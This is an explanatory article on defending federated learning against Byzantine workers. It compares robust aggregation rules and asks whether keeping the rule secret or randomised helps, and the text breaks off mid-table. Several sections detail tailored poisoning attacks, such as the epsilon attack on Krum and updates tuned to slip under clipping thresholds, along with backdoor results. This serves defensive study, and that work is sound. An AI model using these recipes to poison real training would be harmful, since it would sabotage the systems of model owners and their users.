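# Secret and randomised aggregation rules as a defence of distributed training against adaptive attackers

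## Robust aggregation and what an attacker may know

In distributed training, many machines, called workers, share the computation needed to train a machine-learning model, and a central server combines their results. Most research on attacks concerns one variety, federated learning, where the workers may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each worker keeps its own data and sends the server only a proposed change to the model. This protects the data, but it means the server cannot check how a worker arrived at its proposal. A worker that is faulty or controlled by an attacker can send anything. Computer scientists call such a worker Byzantine, after a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

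Since 2017 researchers have designed robust aggregation rules, which combine the proposals in ways that limit what a Byzantine minority can do. Within about two years other researchers had broken several of these rules with attacks built around the rule in use. One response is to keep the attacker from knowing the rule. The server can withhold it, or draw a rule at random in each round from a set of candidates. An objection is Kerckhoffs's principle, a maxim from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a replaceable key. How much secrecy could help depends on how the rules work and how much their failures differ.

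### The training round

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) divides each round of training into three steps. The server sends the current model to the workers. Each worker computes an update from its own data and returns it. The server then combines the updates with an aggregation rule to produce a new model, which it sends out to start the next round. Hospitals or companies that train a model together usually all take part in every round, but in a network of millions of phones the server picks a small subset each time.

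A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and an update is a list of the same length. In most of the theory the update is a gradient: the direction in which the model's error on that worker's data rises fastest. The server therefore moves the model a small step the opposite way:

new model = old model − step size × aggregate of the updates

Averaging is the obvious way to aggregate updates, but it offers no protection. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single Byzantine worker who knows the other updates can make the average equal any vector U. With n workers, the Byzantine worker sends n × U minus the sum of the others' updates. The same holds for any fixed weighted sum that gives every worker nonzero weight.

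### The standard rules

Let n be the number of workers and f the largest number of Byzantine workers that the server expects. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed, treat each parameter separately. Take one parameter and sort the n values that the workers propose for it, so that y(1) is the smallest and y(n) the largest. The median is the middle value:

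median = y((n+1)/2) if n is odd, or the mean of y(n/2) and y(n/2 + 1) if n is even

The trimmed mean discards the b smallest and the b largest values and averages the rest:

trimmed mean = (y(b+1) + y(b+2) + … + y(n−b)) / (n − 2b)

The server must set b to at least the number of Byzantine workers, or an extreme value can survive the trimming.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates x₁, …, xₙ. Each update gets a score:

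s(i) = the sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates xⱼ that lie closest to xᵢ

The server uses only the update with the lowest score. If two scores tie, it uses the one from the worker with the smaller identifier. The score must count only near neighbours. If it counted every update, two colluding workers could get one of their updates chosen. One would send a vector so remote that it drags the centre of all the updates away, and the other would send that centre. Krum's guarantee requires n > 2f + 2 and honest updates that differ little from each other relative to the length of the true gradient. Practitioners often prefer Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks best. It had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) supplied one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

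A rule that compares updates only by distance can accept one that is ordinary in almost every parameter but very wrong in one. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced Bulyan to address this. The server first runs Krum repeatedly to select up to n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages the selected values closest to their median. Bulyan requires a larger honest majority than Krum does, with n ≥ 4f + 3.

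The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. It has no closed-form solution (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018, *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*), so the server approximates it numerically. When the model has only one parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

None of these rules removes the attacker's influence completely. Yin and colleagues proved that, for a well-behaved class of problems, any method's error must grow in proportion to the Byzantine fraction, and that the trimmed mean comes within a constant factor (and some logarithmic terms) of this limit. Fang and colleagues point out that the constant can be large enough for the model to misclassify a large share of its inputs even when the guarantee holds.

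### The ε attack

The attack in *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) shows most simply how aggregation rules fail. Guarantees at the time bounded the distance between the aggregate and the honest average. But training also requires that the aggregate's inner product with the true gradient not be negative, because otherwise the step raises the error. Towards the end of training, the true gradient shrinks to almost nothing while the noise in the honest updates remains, so an aggregate can satisfy the distance bound and still have a negative inner product with the true gradient.

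To bring this about, every Byzantine worker sends the same vector:

attack update = −ε × (average of the honest updates), with ε > 0

The attacker has only ε left to choose, and the attack is tailored if the attacker chooses it with the server's rule in mind. *MixTailor* (Ramezani-Kebrya, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a tailored attack as one in which the Byzantine workers pick their updates so that the aggregate becomes −λg, where g is the aggregate without any attack and λ is as large as the rule allows.

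A small example shows how much the choice of ε matters. Suppose the model has one parameter, four honest workers send the updates −1, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and a fifth worker is Byzantine. The honest updates average 1, so a negative aggregate reverses the step. With n = 5 and f = 1, Krum scores each update using its two nearest neighbours.

With ε = 0.1 the attacker sends −0.1. The two updates nearest to it are 0.5 and −1, at squared distances of 0.36 and 0.81, so its score is 1.17. The lowest-scoring honest update, 0.5, scores 1.36. Krum therefore selects −0.1, and the model moves the wrong way. With ε = 10 the attacker sends −10, which scores 191.25, too high to be selected. The honest updates 0.5 and 1.5 tie at 3.25, and if the server numbered the workers in the order given, Krum's tie-break selects 0.5.

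| Rule | Output, ε = 0.1 | Output, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.78 | −1.2 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trimmed mean, b = 1 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Krum, f = 1 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

The small attack reverses Krum and barely changes the average, while the large one reverses only the average. No single value of ε reverses both, so an attacker has to know which rule to expect. When ε is between 0 and 1, Krum selects the attacker's update. Between 1 and 2, it selects −1, an honest update that happens to point backwards and whose score has fallen because the attacker's update is close to it. Above 2, Krum returns to 0.5. The average turns negative only when ε exceeds 4.

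One Byzantine worker in five cannot reverse the sign of the median here, whatever it sends, because the median stays between 0.5 and 1.5. Two in five can do so in an example from Xie and colleagues, where the honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and the Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median is then −0.1, while the mean of the honest values is 0.1.

Their two theorems generalise these cases, with as many attackers as each rule tolerates. For the median, take n = 2f + 1. If all f attackers send values below the smallest honest value, that honest value becomes the median, and on average it is negative once the true gradient is smaller than σ/√f, where σ measures the spread of the honest updates. For Krum, take n = 2f + 3. The f attackers send identical copies, so each copy has f − 1 neighbours at distance zero, and only its distances to two honest workers add to its score. That score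 stays bounded as the number of workers grows, while the lower bound on every honest worker's score keeps increasing. With enough workers, Krum must therefore select a copy, though at ε = 0.1 the theorem requires more than 884 honest workers.

The attack was much easier in practice. Xie and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 25 workers. When 11 of them were Byzantine, Krum failed at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but withstood the attack at ε = 10. Krum's resistance to large ε explains why it had passed its original tests, in which Blanchard and colleagues used the same attack with a large ε, sending the opposite of the gradient scaled to a great length.

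With 12 Byzantine workers, the median failed at both ε = 10 and ε = 0.1, so the separation in the worked example does not hold for every pair of rules. When Byzantine workers make up nearly half of the total, one small ε can defeat both Krum and the median. Later experiments also used ε = 0.1, including one of the two attacks in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021).

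In their paper on *ByzFL*, a software library for testing robust rules, González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) report that a rule often does well against the threats its designers had in mind and badly against others. They therefore rate each rule by its accuracy under the most damaging attack in a suite.

### Lower accuracy or a planted error

The ε attack is untargeted, meaning it makes the model worse at everything. Fang and colleagues give the example of a firm that sabotages a competitor's system until it is useless. Such an attack takes some design. They tested Krum with 20 compromised workers out of 100, training a simple classifier of handwritten digits. Its error rate was 14 percent without an attack. The rate was 13 percent when the compromised workers sent random updates drawn to resemble the honest ones, and also when they trained on deliberately wrong labels. Updates crafted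 for Krum raised it to 80 percent.

A backdoor is a targeted attack that makes the model commit one chosen error, such as giving a false label to every image that carries a certain mark, but otherwise work normally. The attacker therefore wants high accuracy on both the main task and the planted one. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) reports the two accuracies separately. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), this narrower aim may require fewer Byzantine workers.

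Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, regard untargeted attacks as the more severe threat because they can cripple a model entirely. These attacks do more damage, but an operator will notice a crippled model, whereas a good backdoor does not change the overall accuracy or the general direction of training. A rule can therefore pass the inner-product test of Xie and colleagues in every round and still let a backdoor through. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues say that their randomised defence is not meant for backdoors. Results on untargeted attacks, including theirs, should not be read as evidence about backdoors.

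### What the attacker may know

Theoretical work usually assumes that the attacker has full knowledge. In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, the Byzantine workers know the rule and all the honest updates, and they can cooperate. Because the rule is deterministic, they can compute its output in advance. Experimental work distinguishes more levels of knowledge. Fang and colleagues independently vary whether the attacker knows the rule and whether it knows the honest workers' data and updates. When the server chooses among several rules, there are five things an attacker may know: the rule, its parameters, the honest updates, the pool of candidate rules, and the draw, meaning the server's random choice in the current round.

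An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can tune an attack against it. The ByzFL library includes a version of the ε attack that tries a range of values of ε and keeps the one that pushes the aggregate furthest from the honest average. Each trial runs the server's rule, so the attacker needs a copy of it. Getting one may be easy, because a provider may publish its rule to win its users' trust, as Fang and colleagues observe.

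Knowing the name of the rule may not be enough for the attacker, however. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) uses a variant of Krum that leaves the f most distant updates out of each score, where the original leaves out f + 1. In the worked example this adds one neighbour to every score. The attacker's −0.1 now scores 3.73 and the honest 0.5 scores 3.61, so the server picks 0.5. No positive ε reverses the step under this variant, so an attacker who correctly guessed "Krum" but missed this detail would have wasted the round. This is one small example whose numbers happen to be close, and it would be rash to expect a changed parameter to help this much in general.

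The ε attack requires the average of the honest updates. An attacker who cannot see these updates can estimate them from those its own workers would have sent had they been honest. Fang and colleagues measured how much this estimation weakens the attack, using the digit classifier and the 20 compromised workers described above.

| Rule | Error, no attack | Error, attacker sees only its own workers | Error, attacker sees all workers |
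|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14% | 72% | 80% |
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 52% |
| Median | 13% | 19% | 29% |

An attacker who could not see the other workers' updates did almost as much damage to Krum as one who could, but only a small part of the damage to the trimmed mean. The benefit of keeping updates private therefore depends on the aggregation rule.

No server can withhold everything from an attacker. According to Mouri and colleagues, even an isolated compromised worker has its own data, its training code, and every model the server has sent it. The secret rule produced those models, so they may reveal something about it. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes an attacker who starts with limited knowledge and approaches complete knowledge over successive rounds. Other attacks need no knowledge of the rule.

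The claim that "the attacker does not know the rule" can describe three arrangements. A server may use one fixed rule and keep it secret. Once the attacker discovers the rule, secrecy gives no protection until the server changes it. A server may instead draw from a pool of rules and hide the pool. The attacker then knows neither which rules are possible nor which one is in use, though it can guess at the pool from the published literature. Or the server may publish the pool and hide only the draw. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues use this arrangement, and their attacker may know every candidate rule and every honest update but not the server's random seed. Because the server makes the draw after the updates have arrived, the attacker can learn the result beforehand only by obtaining the means to predict it, and knowing last round's draw does not help it predict the next.

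Suppose the server in the worked example tosses a coin to choose between Krum and plain averaging. An attacker who knew the result could reverse the step either way, by sending −0.1 against Krum or −10 against the average. An attacker who knows only that there will be a toss has to choose a value beforehand, and it will fail against one of the two rules. If the median replaces averaging and the Byzantine share rises to nearly half, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, the toss probably protects very little, since ε = 0.1 works against both rules.

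## The case for assuming that the attacker knows the rule

A server that hides its aggregation rule or its random draw relies on the attacker not knowing it. Long before anyone trained a model, cryptographers settled on a principle about which secrets a defender may rely on. Researchers who want an aggregation rule to withstand a fully informed attacker start from that principle.

### Kerckhoffs and Shannon

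In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, set out six requirements for a cipher that a whole army could use indefinitely. One is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. Another is that its users can remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. Kerckhoffs was referring to the secrecy of the codebooks, tables and machines. Many officers must have access to these, so the enemy may capture a copy in any battle, and commanders in the field cannot switch to a new system at will. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help recapture two towns.

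Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, remark that people often forget Kerckhoffs's demand for a replaceable key. He thought it essential but warned against relying on it, because users in a long campaign might fail to change keys when they should. Until they did, an enemy who had broken one message could immediately read every other message sent under that key.

In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, turned the principle into a formal assumption. The enemy knows every transformation the system can apply to a message and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender chose. Shannon anticipated the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system. He answered that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since users must expect the enemy to find the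 system out eventually. He added that the assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because a codebreaker who cannot tell which of three types of cipher produced a message can treat the type as part of the key and assign each type a probability.

By that reasoning a secret aggregation rule is also a key, and one can ask how good a key it is.

### The rule as a key

Shannon measured the size of a key by the logarithm of the number of possible keys. A server that picks one of eight published rules with equal probability has a key of three bits. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another, has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, or 88 bits, but Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of intercepted English text are enough to determine the key. A server that never changes its rule may use the same three-bit key for hundreds of rounds.

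The number of possible rules overstates the protection that secrecy gives, because an attack designed for the wrong rule may still succeed. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Xie and colleagues, an attack with ε = 0.1 defeated both Krum and the median, so the attacker didn't need to know which one was in use. Keeping parameters secret, such as the number of values that a trimmed mean discards, adds to the possibilities the attacker must consider, but it helps only if the best attack changes with those parameters.

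*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing machine-learning defences, allows a defence to keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker who queries the system cannot extract any information about it. A fixed aggregation rule meets neither condition well. The server has few good rules to switch to, and the attacker can recover the aggregate by subtracting the new model from the old one and dividing by the step size. In the worked example with ε = 0.1, the average, median, trimmed mean and Krum gave four different outputs, so an attacker who knew the honest updates and the step size could identify the rule after one round. Most attackers know less and would need longer.

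The same guide accepts randomness that the defender draws afresh each time, provided that the attacker is assumed to know its distribution. A server that draws a rule after the updates have arrived fits this description, because each draw applies to only one round. But the draw is a much smaller key than those used in modern cryptography, which an attacker has practically no chance of guessing. With two equally likely rules, the attacker guesses correctly half the time and can guess again every round.

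Kerckhoffs's reasons do not all carry over to a server. He was writing about armies, and he conceded that many ingenious schemes would be adequate for a brief exchange between a few people. A server that trains one model over a few days is closer to that case, because it alone needs to know the rule and it never has to send the key to anyone. But the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* lists mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering as ways in which a system reaches the enemy. A data centre faces little risk of battlefield capture, but the other three risks still apply.

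### Guarantees that hold against any attacker

The theory of robust aggregation mostly follows Kerckhoffs's principle, even where the principle goes unmentioned. A worst-case theorem bounds the damage for every possible set of Byzantine updates, including those that an attacker who knows the rule would choose. Newer methods also assume that the attacker knows the rule. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) describes a server that learns how much weight to give each worker, and assumes that the attackers know the whole system and can collaborate.

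The definition in *Fixing by Mixing* shows how such a guarantee works. Let F be an aggregation rule, n the number of workers and f the number of Byzantine ones, with f less than n/2. The rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for any updates x₁, …, xₙ and any group S of n − f workers:

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − mean of S‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖xᵢ − mean of S‖² over the workers i in S)

The server does not know which workers are honest, so the inequality must hold for every group that could be the honest one. The f updates outside that group can be anything, and κ measures how far they can push the aggregate, relative to the spread of the honest updates. Plain averaging has no finite κ.

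In the worked example, the honest updates −1, 0.5, 1.5 and 3 have a mean of 1, and their average squared distance from it is 2.125. The ε attack can make Krum return −1, a squared error of 4, so Krum's κ is at least 1.88 here. A rule with κ = 1/3 would have to stay within 0.84 of the honest mean, so no attacker could reverse the step.

No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 1/3 for one Byzantine worker in five. Suppose, for example, that four workers send 0 and one sends 1. If the worker that sent 1 is Byzantine, the honest updates are identical and the rule must return exactly 0. But the Byzantine worker may be one of those that sent 0. The honest mean is then 1/4, the squared error of returning 0 is 1/16, and the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean is 3/16, which gives κ = 1/3. In this second case the Byzantine worker sends the same update as three honest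 workers and needs no knowledge of the rule, so hiding the rule cannot remove this error.

The consequences for training depend on how much the workers' data differ. Let G² bound the average squared distance between the honest workers' gradients and their mean. With a suitable step size, after T rounds some model has a gradient that satisfies:

‖gradient‖² ≤ 4κG² + C/T

Here C depends on the starting model and on how quickly the gradient can change. The second term shrinks toward zero with more training, but 4κG² remains. If all the workers have the same data and compute exact gradients, G is zero and the attack can only slow training. If their data differ, the server cannot reliably distinguish a Byzantine worker from an honest one with unusual data, and no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient smaller than a constant times (f/n)G².

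Krum and the median do not reach this limit, because their κ does not shrink towards zero as the Byzantine share does. Nearest-neighbour mixing corrects this. Before aggregating, the server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself. If the original rule has coefficient κ, the combination has a coefficient of at most:

κ′ = 8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1)

With ε = 0.1 in the worked example, mixing replaces each of −1, −0.1 and 0.5 with 0.225, and both 1.5 and 3 with 1.225. Krum then selects 0.225 instead of −0.1, and the model moves in the right direction. An attacker who knows about the mixing can still reverse the step by choosing ε between 1 and 2, but the aggregate then falls no lower than −0.25, whereas Krum alone would return −1.

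The experiments in *Fixing by Mixing* trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 17 workers that held very different data. Four of the workers were Byzantine. The researchers ran five attacks, two of which they optimised, and recorded the best accuracy the model reached during training, which was 98 percent without Byzantine workers. The table gives the best accuracy under whichever attack did the most damage.

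| Rule | Lowest accuracy, rule alone | Lowest accuracy, with mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 70% |
| Median | 19% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 75% |

These gains are larger than the theory predicts. With four Byzantine workers in 17, the factor 8f/(n − f) is about 2.5, so the formula gives a κ′ larger than the original κ and does not guarantee any improvement. The trimmed mean already has a κ of the best possible order without mixing, yet one of the attacks brought it down to 27 percent. Testing five attacks also cannot establish the worst case, which only the theorem covers.

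The same experiments tested bucketing, which puts the updates into random groups and aggregates the group averages. It raised Krum's lowest accuracy to 36 percent but cut the geometric median's from 58 to 40 percent. The researchers argue that this extra randomness weakens the worst-case guarantee and that later work should avoid it where possible.

Even with mixing, the attacks cause a loss of at least 19 percentage points. Advocates of hiding or randomising the rule hope to recover some of this loss, arguing that a real attacker who does not know the rule will seldom find the worst case. They can recover only the part above the limit of order (f/n)G², because an attacker can reach that limit without knowing the rule.

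### Defences that failed against informed attackers

The practical reason to assume an informed attacker is that many defences have looked strong until someone designed an attack for them. An attacker who knows how a rule tests updates can look for the most harmful update that still passes. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* presents attacks designed for a newer generation of aggregation rules, most of which clip long updates, filter out suspicious ones, or do both.

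Centred clipping is the simplest of these rules. The server shortens any update longer than a threshold τ to length τ, then averages the updates. The customised attack starts from an honest update and adds γ times a vector that points the opposite way in every parameter. It adjusts γ in ever smaller steps until it finds the largest value that keeps the result's length at or below τ, so that the server doesn't clip it.

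The researchers compared this attack with two older ones. A Little Is Enough shifts the average honest update by a small multiple of the updates' standard deviation, without using knowledge of the rule. The attack of Fang and colleagues was tailored to earlier rules. The table shows the accuracy with τ = 10 when a tenth of the workers were malicious and could see the honest updates. In the tests on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the workers' data differed and the server also used bucketing.

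| Images | No attack | A Little Is Enough | Fang and colleagues | Customised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66% | 49% | 65% | 11% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 84% | 84% | 65% | 58% |
| FEMNIST | 92% | 79% | 65% | 9% |

Someone who tested centred clipping on CIFAR-10 with only the two older attacks would have concluded that it loses at most 17 points of accuracy. The customised attack reduced the model to little better than guessing among ten classes. The attack was almost as strong when the attackers could see only their own workers' updates, leaving the model with 14 percent accuracy.

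Keeping the threshold τ secret would not have helped much, because the attacker did not need to guess it correctly. When the researchers let the attacker guess τ, a guess of 1,000 brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 down to 9 percent. With only one malicious worker in 50, the same guess left accuracy at 11 percent, compared with 64 percent when the attacker used the correct value. An attacker who knew τ could also have used 1,000, so the "customised" results understate the damage that an attacker who knows the rule can do.

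The researchers tested the filtering rules against backdoors, and in these tests some attackers did not know the rule at all. FLAME clips updates and then discards those that point in unusual directions. With a tenth of the workers malicious, an older backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded on 18 percent of the marked images. The new attack reached 79 percent when the attacker knew the rule and 78 percent when it did not. Most of the increase therefore came from a better attack, which a secret rule would not have stopped. Not knowing the rule hindered the attacker more against MDAM, which averages the most tightly grouped set of n − f updates after the workers have smoothed them over time. With a fifth of the workers malicious on Fashion-MNIST, the backdoor succeeded 99 percent of the time when the attacker knew the rule and 61 percent when it did not.

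Some defences worked, at least under certain conditions. With a tenth of the workers malicious, MDAM kept the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST to 1 percent even though the attacker knew both the rule and the honest updates. With a fifth of the workers malicious, centred clipping with τ = 0.1 lost two points on Fashion-MNIST when the attacker used the true threshold, and up to eight when the attacker guessed a larger one. On CIFAR-10, however, a threshold this tight prevented the model from learning even without an attack.

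### The earlier record in image classification

Researchers had already been through a similar cycle with adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a trained model misclassifies them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. Seven worked by disrupting the gradient that attackers follow, without removing the underlying weakness. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. The designers of one of the seven, PixelDefend, had reported 46 percent accuracy under attack and believed that a direct attack on the whole system would be too difficult to compute. Athalye and colleagues replaced the difficult step with an approximation and reduced the accuracy to 9 percent.

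They defined an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. They allowed a defender to keep some things secret, including random values drawn at test time, but held that any convincing evaluation should let the attacker know at least the model's architecture and training algorithm. An aggregation rule is part of a training algorithm, so a defence that works only while the rule is hidden does not meet this standard.

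Adaptive testing then became normal practice, but it did not end the failures. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still defeated all 13 defences they examined. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Running a list of published attacks against an aggregation rule is therefore a weak test, even if every attack on the list once counted as adaptive. The problem has persisted, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

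The comparison with distributed training is imperfect because these attackers had a copy of the trained model and could test attacks on it as often as they liked. A malicious worker cannot copy the other workers' data, and if it does not know the rule, it cannot simulate the server's response exactly. Supporters of secrecy can reasonably argue that this makes their setting more favourable to the defender, but they still have to measure by how much.

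### Secrecy as an added layer

The server still does not have to announce its rule. Kerckhoffs required only that a system should survive disclosure, although he also favoured openness. He urged the French war ministry to give up secret methods and teach its cipher in military schools, partly because officers who had studied codebreaking would make fewer blunders. A server can choose a rule with a good worst-case bound and keep it secret. The bound holds whether or not the attacker knows the rule, because any attack available to an attacker who knows less is also available to one who knows more.

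Secrecy does harm if it leads the designer to accept a weaker rule. The designer can first test the defence with everything disclosed, then measure separately how much secrecy adds. If the server draws its rule from a pool, every rule in the pool should be robust on its own. If none has a coefficient above κ, a bound of κ holds in each round even if the attacker learns every draw in advance. The coin toss between Krum and plain averaging fails this requirement, because an attacker who foresaw the result could set the aggregate to anything whenever the server was about to average. If the server used the trimmed mean instead of plain averaging, it would keep a bound even if the attacker could predict the toss.

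## The case for hiding the rule

A server with a good worst-case bound can hide its rule without weakening the bound. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* that secrecy also lowers the damage an attacker can do from a maximum to an average. Their black-box server does not tell the workers how it combines their updates.

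Byzantine workers hide among the honest ones, and the server knows neither which workers they are nor what attack they have prepared. If the server publishes its aggregation rule, the attacker can design the update that does the most harm under that rule and send it in every round. Zhao and colleagues regard this imbalance in knowledge as the main source of the server's vulnerability, and they see secrecy as a way to correct it. The server can withhold the rule without disturbing the training, because an honest worker needs only the current model to compute its update.

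The customised attack did about three times as much damage as A Little Is Enough against centred clipping on CIFAR-10. If secrecy left attackers with nothing better than attacks like A Little Is Enough, the server would avoid most of the customised attack's damage.

### Attacks, rules and damage

Suppose there are M aggregation rules, numbered 1 to M, and one attack tailored to each. Write α(i, j) for the damage that attack i does to rule j. This is the coefficient κ from *Fixing by Mixing*, except that it refers to one attack and not to every possible one. A tailored attack is the most damaging one available against its own rule:

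α(j, j) ≥ α(i, j) for every attack i

The earlier worked example, with honest updates of −1, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, gives a small table of such values. The server has two rules, Krum and the trimmed mean, and the Byzantine worker can send either −0.1 or −10.

| Attack | Damage to Krum | Damage to trimmed mean | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| −10 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

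Here −0.1 is the attack tailored to Krum and −10 is the attack tailored to the trimmed mean. An attacker who knows the server always uses Krum does damage of 0.57, and one who knows it always uses the trimmed mean does 0.21. If the server always uses the same rule but keeps it secret, the attacker may choose the wrong attack, and the damage falls to 0.12 or 0.06. The damage can never be higher than if the attacker had known the rule.

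Zhao and colleagues concede that this protection may not last, because an attacker can try different attacks, see which harms the model most, and so find the one suited to the hidden rule. They therefore recommend that the server keep a secret pool of rules and draw one at random in each round. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues also expect attackers to eventually discover a fixed rule, but they publish their pool and hide only the draw.

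### From a maximum to an average

Let p₁, …, p_M be the probabilities with which the server draws each rule. The average damage from attack i is then:

D(i) = p₁α(i, 1) + p₂α(i, 2) + … + p_Mα(i, M)

An attacker who knows the pool can test every attack against every rule on its own computers, calculate D(i) for each attack, and use the one with the largest value, D*. If the server chooses between Krum and the trimmed mean with equal probability, D* is 0.32, and the attacker sends −0.1.

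An attacker who does not know the pool cannot make this calculation. Suppose it uses attack i with probability aᵢ, for whatever reason. Its average damage is:

a₁D(1) + … + a_M D(M) ≤ a₁D* + … + a_M D* = D*

The first step holds because no D(i) is larger than D*, and the second because the probabilities add up to 1. The claim that secrecy turns a maximum into an average follows from these two steps alone. In the example, an attacker who is equally likely to send −0.1 or −10 does damage of 0.24 instead of 0.32.

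The inequality is correct, but it shows only that an attacker who does not know the pool does no more damage than one who does, which few people would dispute. It does not quantify the difference, which can be zero. An attacker who happens to choose the best attack every time does damage of D* without knowing the pool. An attacker who starts with poor guesses and improves them satisfies the inequality in every round, even as the damage rises towards D*.

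An attacker may not find it hard to make a good guess at the hidden rule. *SoK* (2025), a survey of poisoning attacks and defences in federated learning, discusses 11 representative defences against malicious updates, so an attacker who reads the literature has a short list to work from.

In the worked example, the attacker does not need to guess the rule. If the Byzantine worker sends −1.5, Krum returns −1, which is damage of 1.88. The trimmed mean returns 0.33, which is damage of 0.21, the same as with −10. No other update does more harm to either rule, so the attacker loses nothing by not knowing the pool, or even the draw. Secrecy reduces the damage only if the most harmful update differs between rules.

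The inequality also compares a secret pool only with a published copy of the same pool, not with the best rule in it. In the earlier example, where the attacker can choose only −0.1 or −10, a server that announced it would always use the trimmed mean would suffer damage of 0.21. A server that secretly tossed a coin between the trimmed mean and Krum would suffer 0.24 on average from an attacker who guessed evenly, because adding Krum increased the damage by more than secrecy reduced it.

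### Two theorems about the draw

Zhao and colleagues also prove two theorems about a server that draws its rule at random. The first gives a condition under which the aggregate points the right way on average, meaning that its inner product with the honest mean is positive. Suppose that an attack reverses some of the rules in the pool but not the others. Let r be the size of the largest negative inner product among the reversed rules, and s the smallest positive one among the rest. The condition is:

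probability of drawing a rule that the attack does not reverse > r / (r + s)

In the worked example the honest mean is 1, so the inner product equals the rule's output. When the attacker sends −0.1, Krum returns −0.1 and the trimmed mean returns 0.63. The server must then choose the trimmed mean with a probability above 14 percent, which a fair coin satisfies. When the attacker sends −1.5, the outputs are −1 and 0.33, and the probability must exceed 75 percent. With a fair coin the average output is −0.33, so training moves backwards even though both rules in the pool are robust. The server cannot check the condition in advance, because r and s depend on the attack.

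The second theorem concerns the whole of training. It assumes that fewer than half of the workers in any round are Byzantine and that the server sets the step size and momentum suitably. Over T rounds, the average squared gradient is then at most:

15 × (average α of the rules in the pool) × G² + terms that shrink to zero as T grows

Here the average weights each rule by its probability, and G² bounds the squared distance between any honest worker's gradient and the true one. The first term has the same form as the 4κG² that limits a single rule. A server can reduce the first term by drawing its more robust rules more often.

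Neither theorem requires the pool to be secret. The first applies to any attack the attacker chooses before the draw, however much it knows about the pool. In the second, each rule's α covers every possible set of Byzantine updates, so the bound would hold even if the attacker knew every draw in advance. Secrecy affects the analysis only through the inequality between the average and the maximum, so its benefit has to be measured.

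### The experiments

Zhao and colleagues trained image classifiers on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 with 200 workers, of whom between 2.5 and 10 percent were malicious. The server sampled 40 workers in each round, so a round included between one and four malicious workers on average. When 2.5 percent were malicious, random sampling would leave about a third of the rounds with none. This is a much lighter attack than the one in *Fall of Empires*, where nearly half of the workers were Byzantine.

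The pool contained Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan. The paper's version of Krum averaged the ten best-scoring updates, so it is a form of Multi-Krum. The trimmed mean discarded a fifth of the values at each end. Bulyan is built from Krum and the median, so the four rules have much in common. A more varied pool might have made the attacker's choice harder.

The researchers used two families of tailored attack, from Fang and colleagues and from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021). Both start from the average of the honest updates that the attacker can see and add a harmful vector multiplied by a factor z. In the first family, the vector has the opposite sign to the average in every parameter, and the attacker looks for a z that gets the update past the rule. In the second, the attacker can choose among three vectors and sets z to do the most damage. Each family has a separate version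 for each of the four rules.

The experiments compared four kinds of server:

| Server | How it chooses a rule | How the attacker chooses an attack |
|---|---|---|
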